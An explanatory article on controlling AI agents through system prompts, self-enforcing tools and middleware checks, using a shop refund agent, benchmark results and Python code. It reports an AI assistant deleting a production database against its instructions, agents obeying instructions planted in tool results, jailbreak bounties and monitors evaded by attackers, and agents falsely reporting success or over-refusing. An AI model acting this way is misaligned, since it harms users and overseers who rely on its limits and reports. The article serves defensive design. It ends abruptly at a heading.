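# Controlling AI agents through prompts, tool design and middleware

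## How an agent acts and the three places to intervene

An AI agent is a language model that acts by calling tools. The model takes in text and produces text. The tools are software functions that query a database, edit a file, send a message or pay out money, and a developer connects them to the model so that certain outputs run a function. In the January 2026 post *Agent Safety is a Box*, Marc Brooker, who works on agents at Amazon Web Services, defined an agent as something that "runs models and tools in a loop to achieve a goal". He argued that the side effects are what to control, since the model's output changes nothing in the world until a tool carries it out.

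The harness is all the software around the model: its prompts, tools, memory, stopping rules and any middleware (code that sits between the model and the tools). *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes an agentic language model as a language model plus a harness. According to Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, the model proposes actions, while the harness prepares what the model sees, executes the actions, stores the state and checks the outcome.

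A developer can therefore change an agent's behaviour considerably without changing the model. *Improving Deep Agents with harness engineering* (Trivedy, 2026) reports that LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, moved its coding agent from the top 30 to the top 5 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a ranking of agents on command-line tasks, by changing only the harness. According to *LangChain's Harness Engineering* (Hightower, 2026), the team limited its changes to system prompts, tools and middleware. In a more controlled comparison, *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) tested five models under five harnesses on 107 medical tasks. The harness, together with its interaction with the model, accounted for about a quarter of the variation in scores. Both results concern how well agents complete tasks. To see whether a harness can also make an agent follow a rule, one has to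 look at the loop itself.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Suppose a user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. Codex first assembles a prompt containing standing instructions, a list of the available tools (each with a name, a description and a schema of the arguments it accepts), some facts about the user's machine, and the request. The model then produces either a final message for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a particular function with particular arguments. In Bolin's example, the call specifies the function "shell" and the command "cat README.md", which prints the file. Codex runs the command, appends the call and its output to the prompt, and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message without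 a tool call, and a single user request may take hundreds of rounds.

The tool call is only data. After the model emits it and before the file opens, ordinary software alone handles the call, and a developer can add any code at that step.

Wang and colleagues give the loop a compact notation. Let s be the state, which covers the conversation so far, the files or database, any plan and the remaining budget. One round is then

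c = C(s),  a ∼ π(· | c),  (o, s′) ∼ U(s, a).

The function C builds the context c, the text that goes into the model. The model π assigns a probability to every possible output given c, and the action a is a draw from this distribution. U executes the action, returns an observation o and updates the state from s to s′, the starting state for the next round. The loop ends when the state satisfies a stopping rule.

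### Three levels of control

Each of the three levels alters a different part of this notation.

At the prompt level, the developer changes C. Adding a sentence to the instructions changes the context c, and therefore the distribution π(· | c). This can make a forbidden action much less probable, but the model can still request it, and U will still execute the request. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an example in which Replit's AI assistant deleted a production database although its instructions forbade it.

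At the tool level, the developer changes U, and with it the set of possible actions. If the developer removes a tool, calls to it have no function to run. Narrowing a tool's arguments blocks some calls, and new code inside the tool can check a call and reject it. A policy-permissive tool carries out any well-formed call, even one that the written policy forbids, while a self-enforcing tool rejects forbidden calls in its own code.

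At the middleware level the developer leaves both the prompt and the tools as they are and inserts a test g(a, s) in front of U. The test computes a predicate, a yes-or-no question about the proposed action and the current state:

if g(a, s) = 1, then (o, s′) ∼ U(s, a); if g(a, s) = 0, then o is a refusal and the tool does not run.

The refusal goes back into the context, so the model can try something else. Real middleware can also change the call's arguments or escalate the call to a person. The idea is old in computer security, where a check that every access must pass is called a reference monitor. LangChain provides hooks for such code before and after each model call and each tool call. *ActPlane* (2026) lists the hooks of Claude Code (Anthropic's programming agent) and the approval policies of Codex as deployed checks of this type, which match tool calls against fixed patterns.

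The levels overlap slightly. Wang and colleagues count output checks as part of U, and one could treat g that way too, but we write it separately because a different team may own it and one check can then cover many tools. Tools also span two levels, because a tool's code belongs to U but its description goes into the context. A warning in the description, such as "use only for delivered orders", is therefore a prompt-level measure.

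A check also governs only the calls that pass through it. Its coverage is the share of consequential actions that do so, and this can be incomplete. For example, Codex runs its own shell tool in a sandbox, a restricted environment for running commands, but Bolin explains that tools from outside servers do not run in that sandbox and have to enforce their own limits.

The comparison excludes training, which changes π, and the choice of model. Both still affect the prompt level indirectly, because the effect of an instruction depends on how π responds to it. A developer who switches models therefore has to measure that effect again. The test g, however, returns the same answer for the same action and state whichever model proposed the action.

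### Reliability, flexibility and auditability

Reliability, for a control, is the degree to which its rule holds over many runs, including runs in which the model attempts to break it. A simple product makes the term more exact:

P(violation) = P(attempt) × P(execution | attempt).

Prompts work on the probability of an attempt. If nothing else stands in the way, the other factor is 1 and every attempt succeeds. Checks in tools or middleware work on the probability of execution, and only they amount to enforcement, which means stopping a forbidden action even when the model attempts it. Suppose an agent attempts a forbidden refund in 1 conversation out of 200. Over 10,000 conversations that makes 50 violations; a check that stops 98% of the attempts leaves one. (The arithmetic is kinder than practice may be, because a better prompt may remove the obvious attempts and leave the ones that a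 check is also likely to miss.)

Rabanser and colleagues define reliability more broadly, as consistency across repeated runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failure, and safety, meaning that failures do bounded harm. They leave safety out of their overall score because an average would hide a rare catastrophe, and the same reasoning applies to controls. They also leave out deliberate attacks, but a control on refunds must account for them because some customers will try to talk the agent into paying. Across 15 models, the researchers found that gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability, so better models alone do not solve the problem.

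Flexibility is what the agent can still do once the control is in place. The most direct loss is the false block, a refusal of something the policy allows. A less visible loss occurs when a developer fixes in advance a sequence of steps that the agent could have adapted. Brooker describes the trade-off in terms of older automation, where fixed workflows are cheap and predictable but can get stuck when a data format changes. People build agents to get past such obstacles, and every constraint removes some of that benefit.

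Auditability is how easily someone who was not present can establish what happened, including which version of a rule was in force, whether a check examined a given action, and what the check's result was and which facts it was based on. United Nations University argues that evaluators should judge the whole system of model, tools, permissions and recovery procedures, and lists a preserved record of events among the things that let a modest model perform dependably. A log of tool calls is only part of such a record, because it shows that a refund went out but not necessarily why.

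### A refund agent with five rules

One example will serve for all three levels. An online shop runs an agent that talks to customers by text. It can look up orders, check a customer's identity, pay refunds and hand a conversation to a human colleague. The shop sets it five rules:

1. Never refund more than the customer paid.
2. Issue at most one refund per order.
3. Verify the customer's identity first.
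4. Explain decisions courteously.
5. Escalate any report of fraud to a person.

Rules 1 and 2 follow examples in Brooker's post, which shows that a shop can reason exactly about its refunds when a deterministic layer outside the agent applies the policy. The other three, added here, concern the order of steps, the manner of speech and the meaning of what a customer writes. These all come up in real customer service, and none can be settled just by comparing two numbers.

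### τ²-bench and its scoring

Much of the experimental evidence on rule-following comes from *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark similar to this example. It simulates service desks for a shop (115 tasks), an airline (50) and a telecom company (114). The agent receives a written policy and tools that read and change a database. A second language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent cannot see. In the telecom domain, the customer also has tools, such as a switch for the phone's airplane mode, and the agent has to guide the customer through the repair.

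The shop and the airline come from an earlier version, *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024). In one of its shop tasks, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items. The policy allows only the return or the exchange, and in that case the customer prefers whichever saves more money and wants to hear both amounts. A run scores 1 if the final database matches the one that a correct return of the bottle would produce and the agent's messages contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64. Otherwise it scores 0. No human or model has to judge the conversation. Telecom tasks instead use assertions about the final state, for instance that the customer's phone service is connected.

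Yao and colleagues summarise the scores with a measure they call pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. If an agent passes c of n runs of a task, the estimate for that task is the number of ways to choose k runs from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k runs from all n. An agent that passes 6 of 8 runs has a pass^1 of 6/8, or 75%, and a pass^4 of 15/70, or about 21%.

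Pass^1 is the success rate, and pass^4 shows how reliable the agent is. The gap between them depends on how the failures are spread across tasks. If an agent's average pass^1 is 85%, its pass^4 would be 52% if every task carried the same 15% risk of failure, and 85% if the agent always failed some tasks and never failed the rest. Actual agents fall between these two cases. In 2024, gpt-4o had a pass^1 of about 61% on the shop tasks and a pass^8 of about 25%, whereas equal risk on every task would have given a pass^8 of 2%.

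A pass does not prove that the agent followed the policy. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent might issue a return without asking the customer to confirm it, which the policy forbids, and still leave the database in the correct state. The tools enforce only some of the policy's rules. They reject a payment method missing from the customer's profile, but they accept any number of paid bags the agent enters, although the policy sets a free allowance by membership and cabin class. It is therefore better for a study of controls to count violations directly as well. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) do this for the airline tasks in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, reporting the share of runs with a wrongful change to the database alongside pass^1.

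The answer keys also have faults. Princeton's *Benchmark* leaderboard for the original airline domain lists 24 of the 50 tasks as having known problems, including wrong answers and contradictions with the policy. Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, corrected tasks in all three domains in *𝜏³-Bench*, which Barres dates to March 2026. Scores from before the corrections need some care, especially in experiments on enforcement, because a check that correctly applies the policy will make the agent fail any task whose answer key contradicts that policy.

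## Steering an agent through its instructions

A system prompt is text that a developer places in an agent's context before the user's first message. It usually describes the agent's job and the rules it should follow, and it ranges from one sentence to a detailed procedure. The agents in τ-bench receive their entire policy in the system prompt.

### How a prompt changes behaviour

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each position it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities:

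p(i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

The model scores each possible next token based on the context, so adding a sentence to the system prompt raises some scores and lowers others. The added sentence cannot rule out any token, because the probabilities are computed from the exponentials of the scores, and the exponential of a finite number is always above zero. A tool call's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it is also above zero. A rule in the prompt may make an agent request forbidden refunds a hundred times less often, but over enough conversations the agent will still request some.

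A developer can remove the randomness by making the model always choose the most probable token. But every customer writes something different, and each message changes the probabilities, so the forbidden call may still be the most probable one for some messages.

The rules also share the context with the user's messages and the tool results, in a single sequence with markers that show where each part came from. The model gives more weight to a sentence behind the system marker than to the same sentence in a customer's message only because it was trained to. The markers also don't determine what counts as an instruction. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) gives the example of an incoming email that asks when a company will release its next model. The email is just information if the user has asked the agent to summarise the inbox, but it becomes a request if the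 user has asked the agent to answer the inbox, and a confidentiality rule in the system prompt may then forbid the answer.

### The refund rules as a prompt

The shop could write its five rules like this:

> You handle refunds for an online shop. You can look up orders, verify a customer's identity, pay refunds and hand a conversation to a colleague.
>
> 1. Never refund more than the customer paid for the order.
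> 2. Refund each order at most once.
> 3. Verify the customer's identity before you pay a refund.
> 4. Explain every decision courteously, including a refusal.
> 5. If a customer reports fraud, hand the conversation to a colleague.

Suppose a customer writes that the kettle from order 1182 has broken and asks for 80 dollars back. The model first has to judge whether the message reports fraud. This one does not, but "I never ordered a kettle" might, and the decision depends entirely on how the model reads the message. Next, the model has to notice that the context contains no successful identity check and request one. It then looks up the order, compares the sum paid with the 80 dollars requested, and checks for an earlier refund, which it can do only if the lookup tool returns refunds. If the customer used a voucher and paid 60 dollars, the model has to enter 60 in the refund call and politely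 explain the difference.

When the customer replies, all five rules apply again, now with more text in the context. If an agent kept every rule in 99% of rounds, and the rounds were independent, it would complete a twelve-round conversation without a violation about 89% of the time.

### What instructions do well

In *From Alignment to Access Control*, Baracaldo (2026) critically calls asking a model to follow a policy and relying on it to do so "Pretty Please" enforcement. Baracaldo concedes that its main attraction is that a developer can attempt any policy with just a prompt.

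For some rules, there are few alternatives to instructions. No formula can define courtesy or distinguish a report of fraud from an angry complaint. Baracaldo gives the example of flattery by chatbots, which no deterministic method prevents, so the best available method works only some of the time.

Instructions can also help an agent handle cases that their author didn't anticipate. Suppose a woman writes that her father, the account holder, has died and that she wants to return his unopened order. None of the five rules mentions this. A model that reads them together can work out that the identity check cannot succeed as written and that a colleague should decide, whereas a coded identity check would reject the request. The rules are also easy to change. The person who owns the refund policy can edit a sentence without touching the tools' code, and the new text applies from the next conversation.

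Good models follow clear instructions most of the time, even under some pressure. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on scenarios in which text from different sources conflicts. When a user asked for something that the system prompt ruled out, the models followed the system prompt in 84.6% of cases on average, and GPT 5.4 did so in 98.3%. On one set of direct requests, adding clauses to the rule, such as an instruction to ignore attempts to override it, raised the average from 78.3% to 93.2%.

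More text did not always help. A further version that prescribed the exact refusal lowered the average to 85.0%, though in this version a run also failed if the model kept the rule but gave the wrong refusal. Each scenario contained only one user message, so the scores do not cover a customer who keeps trying.

The remaining failures have at least four causes. The model may lose track of a rule or give it too little weight, interpret it differently than its author intended, lack a fact the rule depends on, or encounter other text that contradicts the rule. These causes have different remedies, so it helps to identify the cause before rewriting the prompt.

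### Forgotten and outweighed rules

Developers tend to add a line to the system prompt for each complaint, and compliance falls as the lines accumulate. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, gave five models between 10 and 160 rules at once, such as word limits and required or forbidden words. By 80 rules, almost no response followed all of them, regardless of the model or which of four text formats was used. Moving the rules from the system prompt to the user's message helped two models, hurt two and made no difference to one.

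The result sounds worse than it is. If a model follows each rule 95% of the time and the rules are independent, it will follow all 80 in fewer than 2% of responses, and all five of the shop's rules in 77%. Requiring a response with no errors makes sense when any single violation would be serious, but it is too strict for a long list made up mostly of style rules.

*Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) measures the load per rule instead. Each rule tells the model to replace one word with another in a meaningless text, so that a program can score every replacement separately. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, could follow about 37 rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly, and about half as many when every word in the text had to be replaced. Rules in a real prompt are harder to follow because they are less uniform and often conditional. In AgentIF, a 2025 benchmark that Kutomanov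 reviews, even the best model fully satisfied fewer than 30% of instructions taken from real agent applications.

How far back an instruction is in the context also affects whether a model follows it. Kariyappa and Suh gave Gemma-4-31B-IT a system prompt that required answers in English, followed by some harmless conversation and then a request for an answer in French. The model kept to English in 61.7% of cases after one intervening exchange and in none after eight. Yet when they asked it directly whether the request conflicted with its instructions, it answered almost perfectly. The rule was still in the context and the model could still apply it, but gave it too little weight when composing an answer.

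This suggests two simple remedies. A developer can repeat the rules near the end of the context. In one experiment in Kutomanov's review, the share of requirements met rose about 22 percentage points when this was done. The harness can also call the model a second time only to check for violations. In Kariyappa and Suh's tests on three models, the better of two such monitors removed between 81% and 99% of the rule-following failures. When attackers adapted to the monitor, it removed only 45% of failures for GPT-5.3.

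Kutomanov also reports an experiment in which models had to follow formatting rules while solving a second task. Compliance fell most for requirements due at the end of an answer and hardly at all for prohibitions. The shop's agent may therefore follow the ban on second refunds more reliably than the requirement to explain each decision.

### Rules the model reads differently

A model can follow a different interpretation of a rule in its prompt from the one the author intended, especially when the rule is about manner. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2027) compares a chat agent's behaviour with its system prompt. The agent, which ran on GPT-4o, led young adults through four days of reflection about their careers in a randomized trial against written journaling. The trial ran twice, with the prompt rewritten between runs, so the transcripts show the same model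 under two sets of rules. The researchers coded all 17,930 turns using language models they had first tested against human coders.

The second prompt limited replies to two sentences, and 72% of replies complied, compared with 24% under the first prompt's vaguer request to be concise. The second prompt also added a rule to ask "gently challenging" questions, but this had no visible effect. The agent challenged participants in 1.2% of its turns, compared with 1.1% under the first prompt.

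Nepal and colleagues conclude that the agent followed only rules that someone could check from the transcript, but it often broke those rules too. The first prompt allowed one question at a time, yet about 40% of turns contained several. It also required at least fifteen responses from the participant per session, and only 7% of sessions reached that number. Compliance with the two-sentence limit fell from 82% early in a session to 62% after the fifteenth turn. At least one rule about manner seemed to help, since praise fell from 84% of turns to 52% when the prompt warned against it more firmly. The trial randomized people between the agent and the journal, not between the two prompts, and the second run recruited different participants, so we can't be certain that the wording caused any of these differences.

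It is also unclear whether GPT-4o misunderstood "gently challenging" or whether its training outweighed the phrase. Nepal and colleagues cite research that traces flattery partly to the human ratings used to train models, and a model trained to please people may rarely challenge them even when it understands the request. If so, the shop's courtesy rule should be easy to follow, because it matches what the model tends to do anyway, while a rule to be firm with customers who return everything should be hard. For rules of the harder kind, the researchers recommend requirements that someone can count, such as at most one phrase of praise per reply. This makes violations easier to notice, though the researchers do not promise that the model will follow the rule better.

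A rule can even make an agent's behaviour worse. *SOCpilot* (Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues, 2026) used 200 real incidents from a security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's network for attacks. For each incident, two models each drafted one response plan with the policy's rules in the prompt and one without them, choosing from five possible actions. Two of the actions, cutting a machine off from the network and restoring it to service, required approval, and the list of actions said so in both cases. A program counted a violation whenever a plan included one of these two actions and the case file showed no approval.

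| Model | Plans with a violation, no rules in prompt | Plans with a violation, rules in prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36% | 87% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54% | 47% |

The policy text was identical for both models, and three reruns gave nearly the same rates, so chance does not explain the difference. Barbieri and colleagues list several possible causes, including how each model handles instructions and how it plans, but do not settle on one. It would fit the numbers if the models interpreted the policy differently. Because a human analyst reviewed the plans, "restoring a machine requires approval" could mean "leave it out until someone approves" or "put it in so that the analyst can approve it". The models had to return a bare list of actions, so they could not mark one as pending. The rules about restoring machines may also have simply made the model more likely to propose it, as 431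 of the 466 violations concerned that one action.

On the permissive reading, a plan counted as a violation might have been reasonable, and no agent carried out any of the plans. The experiment also tested only approval rules, because the incidents never triggered the policy's other two rules. The experiment is still a good reason to measure each new rule on the model that will use it. The shop would face the same ambiguity if it added a rule like "refunds over 200 dollars need a manager's approval" without saying whether the agent should request the refund or wait.

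### Rules without the facts they need

Better wording cannot help when the model lacks the information a rule depends on. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) describes an assistant whose user, meaning no harm, asks it to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer. The folder holds three files with harmless names. One, the "Team Reference Sheet", contains pay guidance that only managers and the personnel department may see. Nothing the assistant can read marks the file as restricted, so it shares all three.

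Wu and Gong built 60 risky cases of this kind and 60 harmless ones, all about office email and file sharing, and ran five models on them. With a prompt that encouraged the agent to be proactive and get things done, the models broke the policy in 286 of 300 risky runs (95.3%). They then added the organisation's general rules to the prompt but still left out the facts about particular files and people. Violations fell to 122 of 300 (40.7%). The effect varied widely between models. With the rules added, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still broke the policy in 25% of risky runs, GPT-5.4 in 30% and the small GPT-5.4 nano in 85%.

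The rules helped even though the models could not tell which files they covered, because a model that knows the organisation restricts some documents can decline, hedge or stop to ask. Wu and Gong call this self-avoidance and warn against relying on it, because it does not depend on whether the file in question is restricted. It may also lead agents to refuse legitimate requests. Their figures would not show this, because for the harmless cases they counted only violations, which stayed at about 6%. The proactive prompt probably also contributed to the starting figure of 95.3%, as they acknowledge.

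The remedy is to supply the missing fact. Wu and Gong also built a checking program with full access to the hidden records, and it blocked 267 of the 304 violations while wrongly stopping only five harmless runs. The program missed more violations when they deleted records at random. With half of the people, documents and other entities gone, it caught about half of the violations in their test set. Missing information therefore limits a coded check as much as a prompt. In the shop, neither the agent nor a check can reliably enforce the rule of one refund per order without seeing the refund history. If the order lookup returned a field for earlier refunds, a competent model would probably follow the rule without any change to the prompt.

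### Contradictory text and the ranking of instructions

Rules can conflict within a single prompt. In an example from *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026), GPT-5-mini received eight instructions and followed the one that required output in JSON, a structured data format. Doing so broke four of the others, and the model gave no sign of it. The paper proposes having a model rewrite the list once to merge duplicates and note which rule takes priority when two conflict. A careful editor could do the same for a short prompt.

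Text from users and tools is harder to manage because the developer does not write it. A customer can claim to be the shop's manager, and a product description returned by a tool can contain instructions to the agent. McCauley and colleagues found that models resisted instructions planted in tool results 69.6% of the time on average, less often than they resisted users who asked them to break the system prompt's rules. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all of the planted instructions, and Qwen 3 235B resisted about 5%. Models resisted consequential actions more often than changes of style. They refused to close other customers' support tickets in 94% of cases but complied more than half the time when the planted text asked for a different language. Warnings in the system prompt about untrusted tool results raised Grok 4.20's resistance rate from 31% to 89% but did not change Qwen's.

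Developers of models therefore train them to rank instructions by source, an approach known as the instruction hierarchy. The usual order is the system prompt, then the application developer's message, then the user, then tool results. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define it as follows. Start with B₀, the set of all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the set of responses that source i would accept. Going down the ranking,

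Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets overlap, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if they do not.

An agent thus follows a lower-priority source only within the limits set by higher-priority ones. If the system prompt caps a refund at 60 dollars, the agent follows a customer's request for an answer in French, since this only narrows the set of acceptable responses. It disregards a demand for 80 dollars because no acceptable response would satisfy it.

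The definition is exact, but a trained model only approximates it. Guo and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-5-Mini on simple rules, such as never revealing a PIN, while a second model kept generating messages designed to make it break them. Its average score on 16 tests of how well it followed the ranking rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. It did not refuse harmless requests more often, but it scored slightly worse on chat quality and on how well users liked its style.

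*HIPO* (2026) builds the ranking into the training objective, which is to maximise usefulness to the user while keeping expected compliance with the system prompt above a threshold τ. Expected compliance is an average, so a model can satisfy the condition and still break a rule in a particular conversation. Four fixed ranks may also be too few. Coding agents already read instruction files at several levels, and *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) tests models on rankings with any number of tiers. The scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 fell by more than 8% when only the prompt's format changed. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) notes that training data rarely includes cases where two sources set entirely different tasks, and adds 9,544 such examples.

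Guo and colleagues tested such training against determined people by offering 127 participants bounties for making the model break its rules. Participants could refine their attacks as they went, just as a customer who wants a refund can try again. They succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original GPT-5-Mini and on 11.7% against the trained version, where they made an average of 52 attempts per task.

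## Building the rule into the tool

A customer who keeps trying may eventually persuade a model to request a forbidden refund. The request then goes to the function that pays refunds. The developer decides which requests that function can carry out, so it can reject the refund even though the customer persuaded the model.

Developers first redesigned tools to make agents more capable. In their survey of agent design, Guo and colleagues credit SWE-agent, a programming agent, with the first evidence that better-designed commands can raise a model's score without changing the model. These design choices also determine which rules an agent can break.

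### Choosing the tools

The simplest measure is to leave a tool out. If the shop's agent has no tool for changing a delivery address, no customer can talk it into redirecting someone else's parcel. *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) reports that hiding the tools outside an agent's role cut unauthorised calls to zero.

A developer can also replace a general tool with a narrow one. An agent with a tool that runs any database command can look up an order, but it can also change the recorded price. If the tool only accepts an order number and returns the order, the agent can't use it to change the price. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents*, a guide from September 2025, recommends building a few tools that each handle a whole task. For example, one tool can find a free slot and book a meeting, replacing separate tools that list users, list events and create an event. Anthropic recommends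 this to save space in the context and reduce mistakes, but a combined tool also lets the developer add checks between the steps.

Narrow tools help some models and hinder others. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared a set of eight tools for files, searches, web pages and shell commands with a shell alone, which runs any command the model writes. On 500 real software issues, Nemotron-3 30B solved 25.2% with the full set and 10.2% with the shell alone. When it had only the shell, it often tried to call the file tools it lacked, and on a second benchmark 66% of its shell-only runs ended after such a call. The much larger Nemotron-3 550B did slightly better on the software issues with the shell alone (69.4% against 65.8%), at about half the cost. These scores measure completed tasks, not rule-following. The full set also came with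 its own instructions and automatic checks, so the number of tools alone may not explain the difference.

### Typed arguments

A tool's schema can restrict the type and values of each argument, and software can check a call against the schema before the tool runs. A shop's refund tool might accept only the reasons "damaged", "missing" and "returned", so a model that enters "customer is very upset" gets an error. Clear argument names also help, and Anthropic suggests using "user_id" instead of "user".

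Sigdel and Baral (2026), in *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*, tested how much a strict schema helps. Their agent worked on eight software problems with tools for reading logs, searching code and applying patches. One version of the agent received a prose description of the tools, another received a formal schema, and a third received the schema plus detailed error messages that identified the faulty field. The researchers generated the prose and the schema from the same specification, so both contained the same information. Each run allowed 3, 5, 8 or 12 steps.

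| Average per run | Prose | Schema | Schema and detailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls that broke the schema | 5.39 | 3.72 | 3.72 |
| Valid calls that failed when run | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Valid calls that did not help with the task | 0.93 | 3.03 | 3.03 |
| Tasks solved | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent had seven steps on average and wasted nearly all of them in every version. The schema mostly replaced malformed calls with well-formed but useless ones. The model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, is far smaller than anything a shop would choose, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about current agents. The model may also have been too weak to use the detailed error messages. But the remaining errors can be expected with any model, because a schema only checks the form of a call.

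A schema can cap every refund at, say, 500 dollars, but it doesn't contain the price of order 1182, a kettle that cost 60 dollars, so it would accept a refund of 80. To enforce the rule that a refund can't exceed the price paid, the tool has to look up the order in the database.

### A cancellation tool written two ways

Suppose the shop lets customers cancel an order only while it is pending, meaning that the shop has not shipped it yet. The agent's prompt contains this rule, and the cancellation tool looks like this:

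```python
def cancel_order(order_id):
    order = database.get_order(order_id)
    if order is None:
        return "Error: no order has this number."
    order.status = "cancelled"
    database.save(order)
    return "Order cancelled."
```

A customer asks to cancel an order that shipped yesterday, and the model overlooks the rule against cancelling shipped orders. The tool marks the order as cancelled and reports success, so the agent tells the customer that the order is cancelled. The parcel is still on its way and the database is wrong, but neither the conversation nor the log shows an error. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) calls this a silent wrong state. It can occur because the tool is policy-permissive, meaning that it carries out the request without checking it against the rule.

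A self-enforcing version needs one more check before it changes the status:

```python
    if order.status != "pending":
        return ("Refused: this order is already " + order.status +
                ". It remains unchanged. Offer the customer a return.")
```

The model can still make the same mistake, but the order doesn't change. The agent is also told of the mistake during the conversation with the customer, so it can offer a return in its next message.

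When tools are permissive, agents often fail without triggering an error. Reddy and colleagues ran gpt-4o-mini on the airline tasks of τ²-bench and found that in 78% of failures, the final database was wrong although no tool had raised an error. Some of these may have been ordinary mistakes that broke no rule, such as an omitted booking. *NOMOS* (2026) counts violations directly. When an agent ran on a 26-billion-parameter model, 36.8% of its calls that changed data broke the policy, even on a lenient reading of the rule about asking customers for confirmation.

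Many commercial services already enforce their own conditions, since people make these mistakes too. Booking.com's developer page on error handling lists the cases in which a cancellation fails, such as when the guest has completed the stay or a car rental is not yet confirmed. These checks already apply to an agent that uses the service, so adding the same checks in front of it gains little, as Reddy and colleagues found with the benchmark's shop tasks.

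### The refund tool

The cancellation tool checks a choice the model has made. For refunds, the shop can remove the choice by having the tool look up the amount. Duffel's *Order Cancellations*, a documentation page for a flight-booking service, describes a cancellation that works this way. The caller first creates a pending cancellation, and the service returns the refund amount, 90.80 pounds in one example. The service cancels the booking only when the caller confirms, so an agent could tell the customer the exact amount first.

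The shop's refund tool can be simpler, because its rules are simpler. It accepts only an order number:

```python
def refund_order(order_id):
    with database.lock(order_id):
        order = database.get_order(order_id)
        if order is None:
            return "Refused: no order has this number."
        if order.refund == "paid":
            return ("Refused: the shop has already refunded this order. "
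                    "Do not try again. Tell the customer.")
        order.refund = "pending"
        database.save(order)
        payments.refund(order.payment_id, order.amount_paid, key=order_id)
        order.refund = "paid"
        database.save(order)
    return "Refunded " + str(order.amount_paid) + " dollars."
```

The first rule, never to refund more than the customer paid, now holds because the tool takes the amount from the order. The model cannot enter 80 dollars for the kettle, since the tool has no argument for an amount. The money also goes back to the original payment method, so a fraudster who deceives the agent cannot redirect it to another account.

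The second rule, one refund per order, depends on the stored refund status and the lock. Without the lock, two calls arriving at the same moment could both read the order's status as not refunded, and both would issue a refund. This can happen when a model emits several calls at once or when a customer opens two chat windows. The lock makes the second call wait until the first has finished.

These guarantees cover only refunds that go through this tool. If a colleague pays a customer by hand and does not record it, the tool will pay again. The tool also cannot refund part of an order. To allow that, the shop could let the model list the returned items and have the tool add up what the customer paid for them. If it later dropped the second rule and allowed several refunds per order, it would have to check their total:

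(refunds already paid) + (new refund) ≤ (amount paid).

Checking each refund separately would then no longer be enough, because two refunds of 40 dollars on a 60-dollar order would each pass.

### Repeating a call safely

Suppose the payment company receives the request and pays the customer, but the connection drops before the company's reply arrives. The refund tool gets only a timeout, just as it would if the request had never arrived.

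Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, describes this situation formally. Let O(s) be what the agent can observe when the world is in state s. Here

O(s_paid) = O(s_unpaid),

although the right next step is to stop in the first state and try again in the second. No model can reliably choose correctly, however capable it is, because its input is identical in both cases. The tool can solve the problem in two ways. It can let the agent find out which state holds, for example by looking up the payment. Or it can make one action safe in both states.

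The refund tool uses the argument "key" to prevent repeated calls from paying the customer twice. The payment company stores the key with each refund, and if it receives another request with the same key, it returns the earlier result without paying again. Programmers call such an operation idempotent. Because the shop allows one refund per order, the order number can serve as the key. After a timeout, the refund status is still "pending", so the agent can call the tool again and the customer receives the money only once. This works only if the payment company supports such keys and stores them long enough to cover any retries.

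Wang tested three models (Qwen 3.7 Plus, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol) in six kinds of situation, changing only the interface while keeping the task, model, starting data and injected fault the same. When the reply was lost after an action had taken effect, interfaces with protection against repetition reduced duplicate actions by 56.9 percentage points (95% interval 37.5 to 76.4). A related protection applies when data or permissions change between the agent's plan and its action. A guarded write goes through only if the record is still the version the agent read. Such protections reduced unsafe changes by 50.0 percentage points. On a real database, the weaker interfaces produced nine duplicate actions and three unsafe changes, and the stronger ones produced none.

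Wang also tested whether agents would report the outcome correctly when a tool's reply was wrong, such as a success message after a failure. Letting the agent check the actual result reduced false reports by 35.4 points for Qwen and 47.9 for DeepSeek. It made no difference for GPT, which was already cautious about claiming success. Protection against duplicates also helped GPT less than the others.

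Some of the results were nearly certain in advance. Recovery improved by 100 points when an agent could resume an interrupted operation, but an agent without a way to resume could hardly have recovered. And because Wang injected the faults deliberately, the figures apply only after a reply is lost, which may be rare in practice. Still, for a tool that pays out money, preventing even a rare duplicate payment is worth adding one argument.

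When an action is hard to repeat safely, a developer can make it reversible instead. The shop could hold each refund for an hour before paying it, so a colleague can stop a mistaken one.

### Error messages

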